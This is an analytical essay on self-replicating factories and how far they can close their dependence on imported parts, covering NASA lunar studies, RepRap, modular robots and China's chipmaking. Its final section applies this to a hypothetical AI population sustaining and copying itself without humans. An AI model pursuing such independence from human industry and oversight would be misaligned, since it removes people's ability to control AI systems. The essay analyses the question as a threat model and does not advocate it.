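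Tubes may also be harder to make than the short list of materials implies. Klystrons are vacuum tubes, and Ellery expects a lunar industry to build them for solar power satellites. The MIT Space Systems Laboratory study's plan was to import the most difficult klystron parts, about a fifth of the klystron assemblies' mass. An ordinary switching tube is simpler than a high-power klystron, so this does not rule out Ellery's plan, but it suggests that switching tubes could also need vitamins.

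Ellery avoids general-purpose computers by using a separate circuit for each task. The basic unit is an electronic neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the results and switches its output according to the total. Networks of these neurons can in principle carry out any computation. The factory would store its programs in magnetic core memory, which holds each bit in a small magnetic ring. To run a program, it would 3D-print the corresponding circuit.

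Ellery's team tested a two-neuron circuit on a small robot, and it steered the robot around obstacles. The test supports the control method, but it doesn't show that the factory could make the vacuum tubes, and avoiding obstacles is much easier than repairing a furnace. Chirikjian's lunar factory design also relies on vacuum tubes, along with electromechanical relays. Freitas and Merkle describe its circuits as simple but bulky, and report that Chirikjian's group demonstrated the idea with transistors in Lego blocks.

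The main sacrifice is computing power. Even if each ring of core memory weighed only a tenth of a milligram with its wiring, storing the NASA team's 272 billion bits would take 27 tons of memory. The seed factory in the 2016 paper's launch-cost example weighs one ton. Leaving out the map of the landing site and describing each kind of part only once would reduce the memory to about 7 tons. Magnetic tape would be lighter but much slower.

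Processing is an even bigger problem. Replacing the 100 billion transistors in one AI chip with vacuum tubes that each weighed a gram and used a watt would take 100,000 tons of tubes and 100 gigawatts of power. A factory that could make vacuum tubes but not chips therefore could not make the hardware for any AI system like today's.

Replacing chips with vacuum tubes brings the factory closer to parts closure but further from information closure. Ellery wants to minimize human supervision because the machines would multiply too fast for people to manage, but diagnosing faults and supervising repairs are the tasks that need the most computing. If the factory got around this by importing a few good computers or taking instructions by radio, it would depend on a chip industry somewhere else.

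Simple chips might be a better compromise. Ellery objects to the enormous cost and many processes of a modern foundry, but this objection is weaker against a small plant making chips like those of the 1970s. Such chips would be far lighter than tubes and use far less power for the same work.

### A probe that brings its electronics

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, take the opposite approach and import the electronics. Their spacecraft, meant to be buildable with current or near-term technology, would weigh less than 100 kilograms and copy itself at asteroids. A robotic arm would collect metal powder from metallic asteroids and material for an organic binder from carbon-rich ones. A small 3D printer would turn the mixture into parts, which the arm would assemble.

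Borgue and Hein divide the components of each module into those the probe would bring from Earth and those it would make.

| Module | Brought from Earth | Made on site |
|---|---|---|
| Control, communications and instruments | Computers, chips, control systems, sensors, radios | Structures, connectors, antennas, amplifiers |
| Power | Solar cells, electronic components | Supports for the solar cells, connectors |
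| 3D printer | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of actuators, and any laser and optics | Mechanical parts |
| Resource harvesting | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of actuators | Mechanical parts |
| Propulsion | Circuitry, cables, electrical parts of actuators, and any laser and optics | Mechanical parts |

The chips and solar cells are imported for much the same reason Friedman gave. The printers that can make electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, so one would outweigh the probe. The import list even includes the power cables and the electrical parts of the actuators, which move the probe's arm and other mechanisms. Ellery's design, by contrast, depends on the factory making its own electric motors.

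Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate roughly 70 percent of its mass. Their breakdown lists 47 kilograms of replicated modules and 23 kilograms of imported ones, so the replicated share is 67 percent. But the 47 kilograms appear to include the whole printer and the whole harvesting module, which both contain circuitry, cables and actuator parts from Earth. The true share must be lower, but the breakdown does not show by how much.

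Even 70 percent is well below the 90 to 96 percent of the satellite studies. The figure is lower because the probe's task is different, not because prospects had worsened since 1979. A small spacecraft contains a lot of electronics for its size, while a solar power satellite is mostly glass, silicon and aluminium. The probe also has to copy its own printer and mining equipment, which the satellite factories did not have to do. The probe would carry spare sets of the imported parts for its descendants, and once those ran out it could make no more working copies.

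## Why a small imported fraction still limits growth

A factory that imports only 4 percent of each copy can fairly be called almost independent if it makes one copy. But if it keeps doubling, its imports have to double as well, and before long the supplier determines how fast it can grow.

Suppose a fraction v of every ton of output consists of imported parts that the factory cannot replace. Making P tons then requires v × P tons of imports. If suppliers deliver only M tons, the factory can make at most M / v tons.

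| Closure | Imported share (v) | Output per imported ton (1/v) | Highest yearly output on 4 tons of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 tons | 40 tons |
| 96% | 4% | 25 tons | 100 tons |
| 99% | 1% | 100 tons | 400 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 tons | 4,000 tons |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | no limit from imports |

The 25 in the second row is the saving in shipped mass that Friedman pointed out. It is also an upper limit, regardless of the factory's size.

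Suppose a 100-ton factory can make its own mass in a year, v is 4 percent, and a supplier sends 4 tons of imports a year. In the first year the factory makes 100 tons of new machinery. It now weighs 200 tons and could make another 200 in the second year, but that would take 8 tons of imports. With only 4, it makes another 100 tons, and half its capacity sits idle. After ten years it weighs 1,100 tons, but if it had doubled every year it would weigh 102,400.

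Wear lowers the ceiling further. If each machine lasts 20 years, the factory stops growing at 2,000 tons, because it then needs all 100 tons of its yearly output to replace worn-out machines. It could grow larger by reusing imported parts from old machines, if those parts still work.

Better closure raises the limit on output, but a factory that keeps doubling soon reaches the new limit, and only full closure removes it. Going from 96 to 99 percent closure multiplies the possible output by four, which is two more doublings, or two more years of growth if the replication time is one year. Going from 96 to 99.9 percent allows a little over five more doublings.

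If the supplier sends more each year, the factory's long-run growth rate matches that of the deliveries. If v stays at 4 percent and deliveries rise by 5 percent a year, output also rises by 5 percent a year, even if the machines could double every year.

The formula slightly overestimates growth because it lumps all imports together by weight. A factory may need several kinds of vitamin, and it has to stop when the first kind runs out. If it runs out of chips, for example, it has to stop even if it has plenty of ball bearings left.

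### NASA's growth table

Freitas and Gilbreath project the growth of the 100-ton lunar seed in a table. They assume that the seed makes 100 tons a year "of the same materials of which it is composed", which amounts to full closure. The table below takes four of their rows and adds the imports the factories would need if 4 percent of the output came from Earth.

| Working year | Calendar year | Output, simple doubling (tons) | Imports at 4% (tons) | Output, faster case (tons) | Imports at 4% (tons) |
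|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 64 | 8,300 | 332 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 2,048 | 1,236,700 | 49,468 |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 million | 65,536 | 184 million | 7.3 million |
| 20 | 40 | 52 million | 2.1 million | 27 billion | 1.1 billion |

In the simple case, each factory builds one copy of itself a year. Setting up the seed takes the first working year, so there are N = 2^(T − 1) factories after T working years. After 10 working years there are 512 factories, which total 51,200 tons at 100 tons each.

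The output formula accompanying the table is wrong. It gives the yearly output as 100 log₂ N, which for 512 factories is only 900 tons, less than 2 tons each. The table uses 100 N, which follows from the assumed 100 tons per factory.

The yearly outputs are for working years, each of which takes two calendar years. The 512 factories therefore make 25,600 tons and import 1,024 tons per calendar year.

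Factories multiply faster if they cooperate. In simple doubling, each factory spends a year building a copy of itself, and all the copies start work at the end of the year. If the factories instead work together on one new unit at a time, each unit can start helping as soon as it is finished. Two factories need half a year to build the next one, three need a third of a year, and N need 1/N of a year. The number of factories then grows about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling.

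This is what Freitas and Gilbreath call the "optimum case". It assumes perfect cooperation, which becomes hard to believe as the number of factories grows. A thousand factories would have to share the work and finish a new 100-ton factory about every nine hours, with no delays for transport or for castings to cool.

The formula for this case, T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, also omits a year. After the setup year there is one factory, which needs a full year to build the second, but the formula allows only half a year. Adding the missing year reduces the number of factories in working year 10 from 12,367 to 4,550 and the output to 455,000 tons, about a third of the printed figure.

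The best-known claims in this part of the study come from the faster case. Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion tons after 18, which they compare to the industrial output of all humanity. Their table gives 3.7 billion tons for year 18, which is calendar year 36.

These errors change the dates but not the effect of imports. Even under simple doubling, the factories at working year 10 need 2,048 tons of imported parts, the mass of twenty complete seeds. Metzger and colleagues assume a launch price of about $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and four kilograms in orbit for every kilogram landed near the Moon's poles. At those rates, launching the parts would cost about $82 billion. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, gives a price of $1,400 per kilogram for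 the cheapest rocket of 2020, which would lower the cost to about $11 billion. Fewer than three further doublings of the factories would bring it back to $82 billion.

Freitas and Gilbreath's advice to import the last 5 or 10 percent therefore does not fit their growth table. The advice makes sense for one factory or a few. They drop it for the largest projects, which they write are hard to envision without complete materials and energy closure and almost complete information closure.

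One of those projects is to give Mars a thin, breathable atmosphere. A 100-ton seed would multiply for 36 years, doubling 36 times, until the factories could release 220,000 tons of oxygen a second. If 4 percent of each factory came from Earth, the project would need about 275 billion tons of imported parts, nearly 70 times Freitas and Gilbreath's figure for humanity's yearly industrial output.

### Buying the missing parts

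A growing factory can need fewer imports each year if its closure improves quickly enough. Imports equal v × P, so the imported share v has to fall faster than output P rises. When output doubles, v must drop by more than half for imports to fall.

Shubov proposes a "guided" self-replicating factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid. It would make almost all of its parts from local material, but it would import the most complicated machinery and rely on people to run it. Shubov thinks a fully autonomous factory might have to wait for technologies that are centuries away. He expects closure to improve too slowly, at least at first, to keep total imports from rising as the factory grows. Once growth becomes exponential, the total payload from Earth may be larger than it was while the colony was being set up, even though each ton of new machinery contains less imported material.

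That payload includes people. Shubov estimates that each time the factory doubles in size, the number of astronauts needed to run it grows by a factor of slightly less than two. If the factor is 1.9, then after twelve doublings the factory is about 4,100 times its original size and the crew about 2,200 times. Better machines save some labour, but the colony still needs a rapidly growing supply of people, at least until enough are born there.

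Shubov's colony would pay for its imports by selling platinum and similar metals to Earth. A partially closed factory can keep growing as long as it earns enough to buy what it lacks and its suppliers can keep up. But each time the colony doubles, its earnings must double too. Freitas and Gilbreath write that a self-replicating plant extracting gold from seawater would soon produce so much that gold would lose its scarcity value. The same objection would apply to platinum.

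### Climbing towards closure

Metzger and colleagues plan to cut the imported share to zero before the industry becomes large. Their lunar industry would start with machines that cannot copy themselves and work towards full closure over six generations.

The first set of equipment would weigh about 7.7 tons. It includes a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that assemble the parts. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of this, or 5 percent, close to the imported share projected in the older studies.

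Metzger and colleagues assume that second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals, because their alloys are crude. They compare the plan to starting with machines of the 1700s and advancing through the 1800s and 1900s in a few decades. They expect this to go faster than it did on Earth, partly because people would supply the parts that are hardest to make early on.

| Generation | Where the electronics come from | Share made on the Moon | Machine mass compared with the first generation |
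|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines from Earth | none | 1 |
| 2 | Boxes of electronics from Earth | none | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | Crude local components, plus boxes from Earth | a little | 2.5 |
| 3 | Local circuit boards and cases, chips from Earth | 90% | 1.5 |
| 4 | As before, while the industry builds machines to make chips | 95% | 1 |
| 5 | Local chips | 99% | 1 |
| 6 | Everything local | 100% | 1 |

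Generation 2.5 counts as half a step because its machines work alongside those of the second generation and are no more advanced. They make additional materials, such as plastics and rubber.

If electronics stay at 5 percent of the machinery and everything else is made locally, making 90 percent of the electronics on the Moon cuts the imported share to 0.5 percent, so each imported ton supports 200 tons of machinery. Making 99 percent of them there raises that to 2,000 tons. These figures are only a rough guide, since the early robots also need motors and cameras from Earth.

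Metzger and colleagues ran the model at two speeds. Both runs assumed two years between generations and sunlight 70 percent of the time. At full speed, the programme lands 41 tons on the Moon in total and ends with up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half speed, it lands 12 tons and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots.

The slower programme needs fewer launches because it puts off most of its growth. Until the industry can make its own electronics, it has to import some from Earth for every machine it adds. At half speed, the industry stays at around 100 tons until it reaches full closure, then starts to grow exponentially without further imports. Metzger and colleagues estimate that this delays the benefits by about eight years, which whoever pays for the launches might accept.

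The modellers suggest that the plateau at 100 tons may be significant because it matches the mass of the NASA seed, and they conclude that this is the right order of magnitude for an industry just short of closure. The match is weak support because the NASA team chose 100 tons as a trial value and the plateau depends on how far the modellers slowed production.

The total launch mass also depends on how fast the robots work. In another set of runs, it rose to about 83 tons when robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, and fell to about 12 tons when they worked three times as fast. If the robots are slower, more of them are needed, and the early ones all come from Earth. The programme could avoid the extra launches by taking another six to eight years.

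Printing speed is a bigger problem. The commercial 3D printers that Metzger and colleagues looked at made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, and at that rate a generation might need ten years to build the next. The team assumes 0.5 kilograms an hour in the full-speed case and proposes casting many of the parts in moulds made by the printers.

Metzger and colleagues also ran the model without full closure to see what closure contributes. If the industry never makes its own chips, the mass it needs from Earth grows exponentially along with the industry. They found that although chips weigh very little, launching just the chips becomes too expensive within a few decades.

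Making 99 percent of the electronics locally would not be enough either. Metzger and colleagues expect the finished industry to triple every year, which would take it past the energy use of the United States in about a decade. Suppose an industry of 40,000 tons triples while importing 1 percent of its electronics, or 0.05 percent of its mass. In the first year it adds 80,000 tons and needs 40 tons from Earth, about as much as the full-speed programme launched in total. Seven years later it needs more than 87,000 tons a year from Earth.

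The plan depends on making chips on the Moon, the hardest step to close. The third generation builds 80 tons of construction equipment, ten times the mass originally landed, so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories for making chips. The fourth sets aside 10 tons of metal to reinforce the buildings. The first chip-making machines would contain chips from Earth, and the chips they made would be less advanced than Earth's but good enough for simple machinery.

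Metzger and colleagues point out that one laboratory could supply chips to the whole Moon, much as a few plants supply most of the world, so the industry would not need a chip plant for every set of equipment. This partly answers Friedman's objection about the weight of chip-making equipment.

But the percentages in the table are targets that the modellers chose. They used the model to calculate how much the industry must launch if it meets those targets, not to test whether it would meet them. Metzger and colleagues support the last steps by predicting that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines as easily as people do. Building these machines is hard for people, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers to do it. If the industry misses its targets, Metzger and colleagues say it can slow its growth to keep the launches affordable. It would then have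 to wait for deliveries, like any other partly closed factory.

### A fixed stock of parts

A factory can also take all its vitamins at the start. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes a single launch to a large asteroid called Atira. The payload is a base station, four robots known as spiders, and enough imported parts to build about 3,000 more. In Jensen's simulation, the machines take 12 years to turn the asteroid into the framework of a rotating space station almost five kilometres across, which could eventually house more than 700,000 people.

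Each spider consists mostly of tiles made from melted asteroid rock, but it also needs one module of electronics and motors, eight solar cells and six connectors, all from Earth. Jensen puts the local share of the machines at 95 to 99 percent and describes the system as having full closure until these imported parts, called vitamins, run out. "Partial closure with a large stockpile" would be a clearer description.

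A fixed stock of imported parts limits the number of copies to the stock divided by the amount each copy uses. If each spider uses one module, 3,000 modules make 3,000 spiders. Making the frames entirely from asteroid rock, or ten times heavier, would change the percentage of local material but not the number of spiders.

Exponential growth uses up a stock quickly. Going from 4 spiders to 3,000 takes fewer than ten doublings. One spider can build another in 120 hours, so with unlimited tiles the spiders could use all 3,000 modules in about seven weeks. Taking 6,000 modules instead would keep them replicating for only five more days.

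In practice, the tiles would run short first. The base station makes seven an hour and each spider needs thirteen, so the station alone can make enough for one new spider about every two hours. At that rate, the imported stock would last around eight months. A factory may therefore be limited at first by its own production and only later by its imports.

Jensen gets far more work out of the stock by having the spiders build simpler machines that need almost none of it. The simulation produces over 23,500 of these machines, including trucks, diggers, rock crushers and truss assemblers. They are powered by springs or by Stirling engines, which run on external heat, and controlled by gears and cams, like 18th- and 19th-century clockwork. Their parts need to be accurate only to about a millimetre and can be made of impure metal or ceramic.

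The helpers make the project possible, because the base station alone would need more than 4 million years to make the tiles for the whole station. A truss-building machine makes a metre of truss in about nine minutes, while a spider takes about six hours. The helpers do the repetitive work, so the 3,000 sets of electronics can be used for tasks that require judgement.

This loosens the limit but does not remove it, because the spiders still have to load the helpers, adjust them and wind their springs. The number of helpers that can work therefore depends on how many each spider can look after. The simulation has about eight per spider. Most of the helpers exist only as rough designs, so Jensen's estimates of their build times are uncertain.

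The stock must also last for the whole project. Jensen's simulation builds almost all the spiders that the supplies allow, which leaves few spare modules to repair breakdowns during the 12 years. Jensen accepts a limited stock because the spiders only need to finish one large job, not replicate indefinitely. An industry that had to sustain itself indefinitely would use up its stock on repairs even if it never grew.

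## How far real machines and economies have closed the loop

Nobody has built the self-replicating factories that NASA, Metzger and Jensen describe, but engineers have built machines that do parts of what such a factory would do. The NASA team's demonstration plan gives a scale for comparing these machines. In Phase A a system makes copies from finished parts, in Phase C from bars and sheets, and finally in Phase D from ore and soil.

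Even Phase A includes what Freitas and Gilbreath call the Fertility Test, in which the copy has to build a copy of its own. A real machine can fall short because its supplies are too refined or because people do some of its work, and most fall short in both ways.

### Robots that assemble ready-made modules

The simplest physical replicators date from the 1950s. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a set of wooden blocks by Lionel and Roger Penrose that lie on a shaking surface and have edges that can interlock. If two blocks are already hooked together, the shaking makes loose blocks hook together in the same way. This process copies the arrangement of the blocks, but a carpenter has to make them.

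Later machines moved under their own power. In 2002 Matt Moses built a robot arm from 16 kinds of snap-together parts. Given enough parts, it could build a copy of itself, but its structure was so flexible that it needed outside help to finish. A year later Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds, partly because it started with a few large subsystems and had three assembly stations. In that respect it was similar to NASA's fuse-inserting robot.

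In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues built robots from cubes held together by electromagnets on their faces. Each cube was cut in two along a diagonal so that one half could turn against the other, which let a stack of cubes bend like an arm. A stack could build a second stack as long as someone fed it more cubes, each with its moving parts and magnets already built in.

Recent work still starts from ready-made modules. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) argues that robots should be built from a few simple kinds of module so that they can grow by adding more. In the experiments, robots also repaired themselves with modules from their surroundings or from other robots. Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* presents this as a step towards self-sustaining "robot ecologies". But a group of robots that could only swap modules would shrink as the modules wore out, unless a factory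 made more.

The robot in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) walks like an inchworm over a lattice of blocks and adds to it, and one robot can hand a block to another. Matching shapes on the blocks and on the robot's feet guide each piece into position, so the blocks supply some of the precision. The robot's four main kinds of module are powered joints, spacers, gripper feet and block carriers. Robots like these might eventually assemble more robots, but so far they have assembled only the lattice.

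*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct recent attempt to build a robot that copies itself. The robots are made from one kind of module, which has two triangular halves, two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". To reproduce, a seal crawls to five loose modules in turn and picks each up with its magnets. The new modules then fold from a flat sheet into a second seal, and the two robots twist apart.

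Zhang and colleagues use a simple index to track where the modules end up. If each robot has n modules, they add the number of original modules still in the parent to the number of new modules in the offspring, then divide by 2n. A score of 1 means the parent has kept all its modules and the offspring consists entirely of new ones. Both designs scored 1, so the parent had produced a complete second robot instead of splitting in half.

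A person steered the parent throughout with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right, and judged by eye whether each module had attached. Each design succeeded once, and nobody has tested whether the offspring can reproduce. The experiment falls short of Phase A because the assembly was not autonomous and the Fertility Test was not done.

Hod Lipson worked on both the new robots and the cubes of 2005. The new robots can use modules scattered loosely on the floor, whereas the cubes needed a more orderly supply, but they can do so only with a human driver. After 21 years of this research, the robots can work in less tidy surroundings, but the parts they are supplied with are no simpler. Each module comes with a motor, a battery and a computer inside, so it already contains nearly everything that is hard to make.

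### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a free, open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, makes parts but cannot assemble them. It melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers, and with the right files it can print the plastic parts for another RepRap. A person then buys the remaining parts and assembles the machine.

This division of labour was deliberate. Jones and colleagues observe that machines are accurate and tireless but fumble at tasks a small child could manage, while people have skilful hands. They compare the printer's owner, who gets useful plastic goods for helping it reproduce, to a bee that gets nectar for helping a flower reproduce. They also point out that almost every living species depends on others, apart from a few microbes that live on minerals alone, and see little reason for a machine on Earth to be more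 self-sufficient than most species are.

The first copy started work in May 2008. The parent printer had made all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself in about 20 minutes. The copy worked as well as its parent, but only after careful adjustment. The person adjusting it needs callipers or a similar tool, which the printer cannot make.

The share of itself that RepRap makes depends on how one counts.

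| Basis | Share the printer makes |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| The same, with plain bearings instead of ball bearings | 57% |
| Number of parts, including nuts, bolts and washers | 13% |
| Mass (second version of the printer) | at most about 20% |

Jones and colleagues give the first three figures, and the mass figure follows from their data. The printed parts of the second version have a volume of 1,110 millilitres. In solid polylactic acid, the plastic they prefer, those parts would weigh about 1.4 kilograms, or about 20 percent of the printer's 7 kilograms. The first version weighed 14 kilograms and had only slightly more plastic, so its share by mass was nearer 11 percent. The share by count is 48 percent for both versions.

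None of these percentages measures difficulty. Fasteners are 73 percent of the parts, and the printer makes none of them. But a lathe can make bolts, and Jones and colleagues note that glue could replace most of the fasteners. The motors and circuit boards are few but far harder to make. Ellery lists the gaps as threaded steel rods, the means of joining parts, motors, electronics and sensors. The printer would also need a wrist and hand to assemble its own copies, and it would need to move around and dig to gather its own materials.

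Ed Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, the source of the 48 percent figure, projected that the share would rise to 67 percent after a redesign, and to 94 percent if the printer gained three new tool heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible plastic. The 94 percent excludes fasteners. Counting them would lower it to about 25 percent if their number stayed the same. The RepRap project later put the share at 70 percent on its website and said that future versions would make their own circuits, "though not their electronic chips".

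Motors have come closer to closing the loop. By 2016 Ellery had printed the steel layers of a motor core, but someone still had to wind the wire on a bobbin and fit it over the core. A decade later a group at MIT printed a working motor in about three hours, from materials costing about 50 cents. According to *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi Material Extrusion*, the only step left after printing was to magnetise the magnets. The motor moves back and forth in a line rather than turning a shaft, as RepRap's motors do. MIT EECS's *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* lists printed rotary motors among the group's future goals. The printer also needs its magnetic and conductive materials ready-made, so the work belongs to Phase C and does not advance Phase D.

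RepRap is hard to place on NASA's scale because it does part of Phase C without having passed Phase A. It makes some of its own parts from feedstock, which a robot that only assembles modules cannot do, but people have to put those parts together.

With people's help, the RepRap spread quickly. Jones and colleagues count four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and estimate about 4,500 machines two and a half years later. (The total includes an unknown number of related printers that did not come from a RepRap.) That works out to a doubling every three months, whereas NASA's team allowed a year. A RepRap can print a set of its own plastic parts in about three days, and the imported parts did not limit growth because hardware shops and electronics suppliers could easily meet the demand from a few thousand small printers. If RepRaps had kept doubling at that rate for another five years, there would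 have been nearly five billion of them, too many for the world's supply of motors.

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no artificial machine had yet copied itself from raw materials without assistance. This was still true of the robots of 2025 and 2026.

### From a car plant to a whole economy

No single machine is close to Phase D, but whole industries routinely start from ore. Freitas and Merkle give the example of the River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Ford began building in 1918 on an 1,100-acre site. Ships brought iron ore, limestone and timber from Ford's mines, quarries and mills in northern Michigan, and coal came from its fields in Kentucky and West Virginia. The plant had a hundred miles of internal railway and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 percent closure in making and assembling car parts.

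Ford's plantations in Brazil supplied only a tiny part of the rubber the company used, so the claim that its rubber came straight from them overstates their role. Leaf blight ruined much of the crop, and Ford sold the plantations in 1945.

A more serious problem is that the Rouge made cars, while a closed Rouge would have had to make its own blast furnaces, presses, lathes, cranes and locomotives. Freitas and Gilbreath mention an old argument against self-replicating machines, that an assembly line can make a car but "no number of automobiles will ever be able to construct an assembly line". The argument fails against replicating machines in general, but it describes the Rouge well. Ford had toolrooms for making dies and fixtures, yet it bought many of its machine tools from specialist firms. At its peak the complex also employed about 100,000 people. The Rouge shows that one company can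 bring production from ore to finished car onto a single site, but nobody seems to have worked out how much of a second Rouge it could have built.

If we count the firms that made Ford's machine tools as part of the system, and then the firms that supplied those firms, the boundary widens until it includes most of industry. Friedman's "existence proof" starts with that wide boundary, but the economy it relies on includes people. Freitas and Merkle offer two replies to that objection, but neither shows that the machines could operate without people.

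If workers never aged, they would be a fixed stock, much like the electronics modules for Jensen's spiders. The economy could last, but it could grow only as far as the same people could manage more machines. Each fatal accident would remove a worker the factories could not replace.

The second reply was that such an economy counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. Jones and colleagues draw a distinction that shows what this reply leaves open. In "assisted" self-reproduction, a machine lacks at least one critical subsystem, and people or something else compensate for it. In "autotrophic" self-reproduction (biologists use the word for organisms that feed themselves), the machine works from raw materials without help. They describe all of human engineering as a vast reproducer that copies itself with humanity's assistance.

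Freitas and Merkle's definition of self-replication allows for outside help, so it covers a human-run economy. It also covers RepRap, which stops replicating when its owner stops working on it. Industry has long produced more industry, but machines and people did this together, so the record doesn't show how machines would do alone. To judge that, we have to look at how much of the work people still do, which the definition doesn't consider.

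### China's attempt to make its own chips

The world economy achieves closure with human labour, and a smaller group of industries might too. China's attempt to make advanced chips without foreign help is a rough test of how much smaller that group could be. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, millions of engineers and a government willing to spend heavily. It has ample labour, so anything it still cannot make must be held back by something else, such as missing machines, materials or know-how.

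박 (2026), in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*, dates China's push for semiconductor self-sufficiency to May 2019, when President Xi Jinping declared the start of a new "long march" just after the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei. Seven years later, the biggest gap was still lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon.

Chinese chipmakers depend on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light through a layer of water to print finer patterns. These machines are a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. A DUV machine can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and can reach about 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times. The extra exposures take machine time, so a plant that relies on them needs more machines for the same output.

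In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing China's first home-grown immersion chipmaking machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year. The Chinese machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan said that making a few such tools is different from making tools fit for mass production, which must stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

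China has come close to qualitative closure, one of NASA's three grades, for immersion machines, because it can make such a machine. It does not yet have the other two, quantitative and throughput closure, because it cannot make enough machines or make them fast enough.

The same distinction applies to a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would make these machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Progress looks faster than the forecast implied, but five untested machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still turn out right. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* therefore goes too far in treating the July news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

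Components are a further source of dependence. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), some of whose engineers had moved to Aishengna, said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its own lithography machines for printing wafers came from China. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) adds that the machines were moving into volume production. SMEE's figure is comparable to the 90 to 96 percent of the old satellite studies and, like theirs, does not measure how hard the remaining components are to make. This matters because a lithography machine cannot print without its lens or its light source.

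For the most advanced chips, China was further from closure. Its EUV prototype had not produced any chips and was years from production. The United States prevents China from buying ASML's EUV machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lead that market. 박 reports forecasts that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would struggle to mass-produce even older types within two or three years.

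Chinese firms do better in other kinds of equipment, such as machines that etch and deposit layers of material. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that Chinese-made tools were about 35 percent of those installed at chip plants in China in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Their share of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment was only about 23 percent, according to another Korean report, by 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. This share is most likely lower because imported machines cost more.

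If the share of installed tools kept rising by ten points a year, it would reach 100 percent around 2032. I would not put much weight on that date, because the tools China has replaced so far are probably the easier ones to replace.

WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that China has acquired hundreds of ASML's DUV lithography machines in recent years. Unlike the modules in Jensen's spiders, a lithography machine is not used up by what it makes, so these machines can print chips for years. But they wear out, and they need spare parts and servicing that foreign governments could cut off. The Straits Times' report gives this as one reason China's own machines matter, even if they are worse.

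China's imports reflect commercial choice as well as what it cannot make. Its chipmakers want to compete, so they buy a foreign machine when it is better or cheaper and the rules allow it. A country that was completely cut off would make do with cruder equipment and might close more of the gap, but its chips would be worse. But China also had advantages that an isolated industry would lack. It could study ASML's machines, hire people with experience abroad and keep buying parts while it learned to replace them.

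China's chip trade grew along with the industry. China exported $216 billion worth of chips in the first seven months of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier (Ma, 2026, *China’s chip exports nearly double in Jan-Jul*). Its chip imports rose 52 percent in the first five months, according to customs data reported by the Russian outlet Lenta.ru (2026, *Партнер России нарастил импорт чипов на 52 процента*). Higher prices may explain part of both increases, and many imported chips leave the country again inside phones and computers. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of the year. In July the head of its customs service said the country would broaden its imports of advanced equipment and key components through 2030 (Xinhua, 2026, *China to expand imports of advanced tech equipment in 2026-2030*).

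## What carries over from a lunar factory to AI on Earth

China is trying to do without foreign suppliers, but it still has more than a billion people. A self-sufficient AI population would have to do without foreign suppliers and people. In January 2026 Cotra defined such a population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could keep making more copies of themselves until they reached hard physical limits if every human suddenly died.

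In NASA's terms, AI independence from human industry is full closure, except that the "factory" is however much of world industry the AI systems need. Each kind of closure in a lunar factory has a counterpart for AI on Earth.

| Kind of closure | What the AI population would have to do for itself |
|---|---|
| Materials | Mine and refine quartz, copper, iron and the rest, and make the gases and acids that chip plants use |
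| Parts | Make chips, robots, pumps and transformers, and the machines that make them |
| Energy | Run, repair and eventually replace power plants and power lines |
| Information | Direct all of this work, including the parts of it that nobody has written down |

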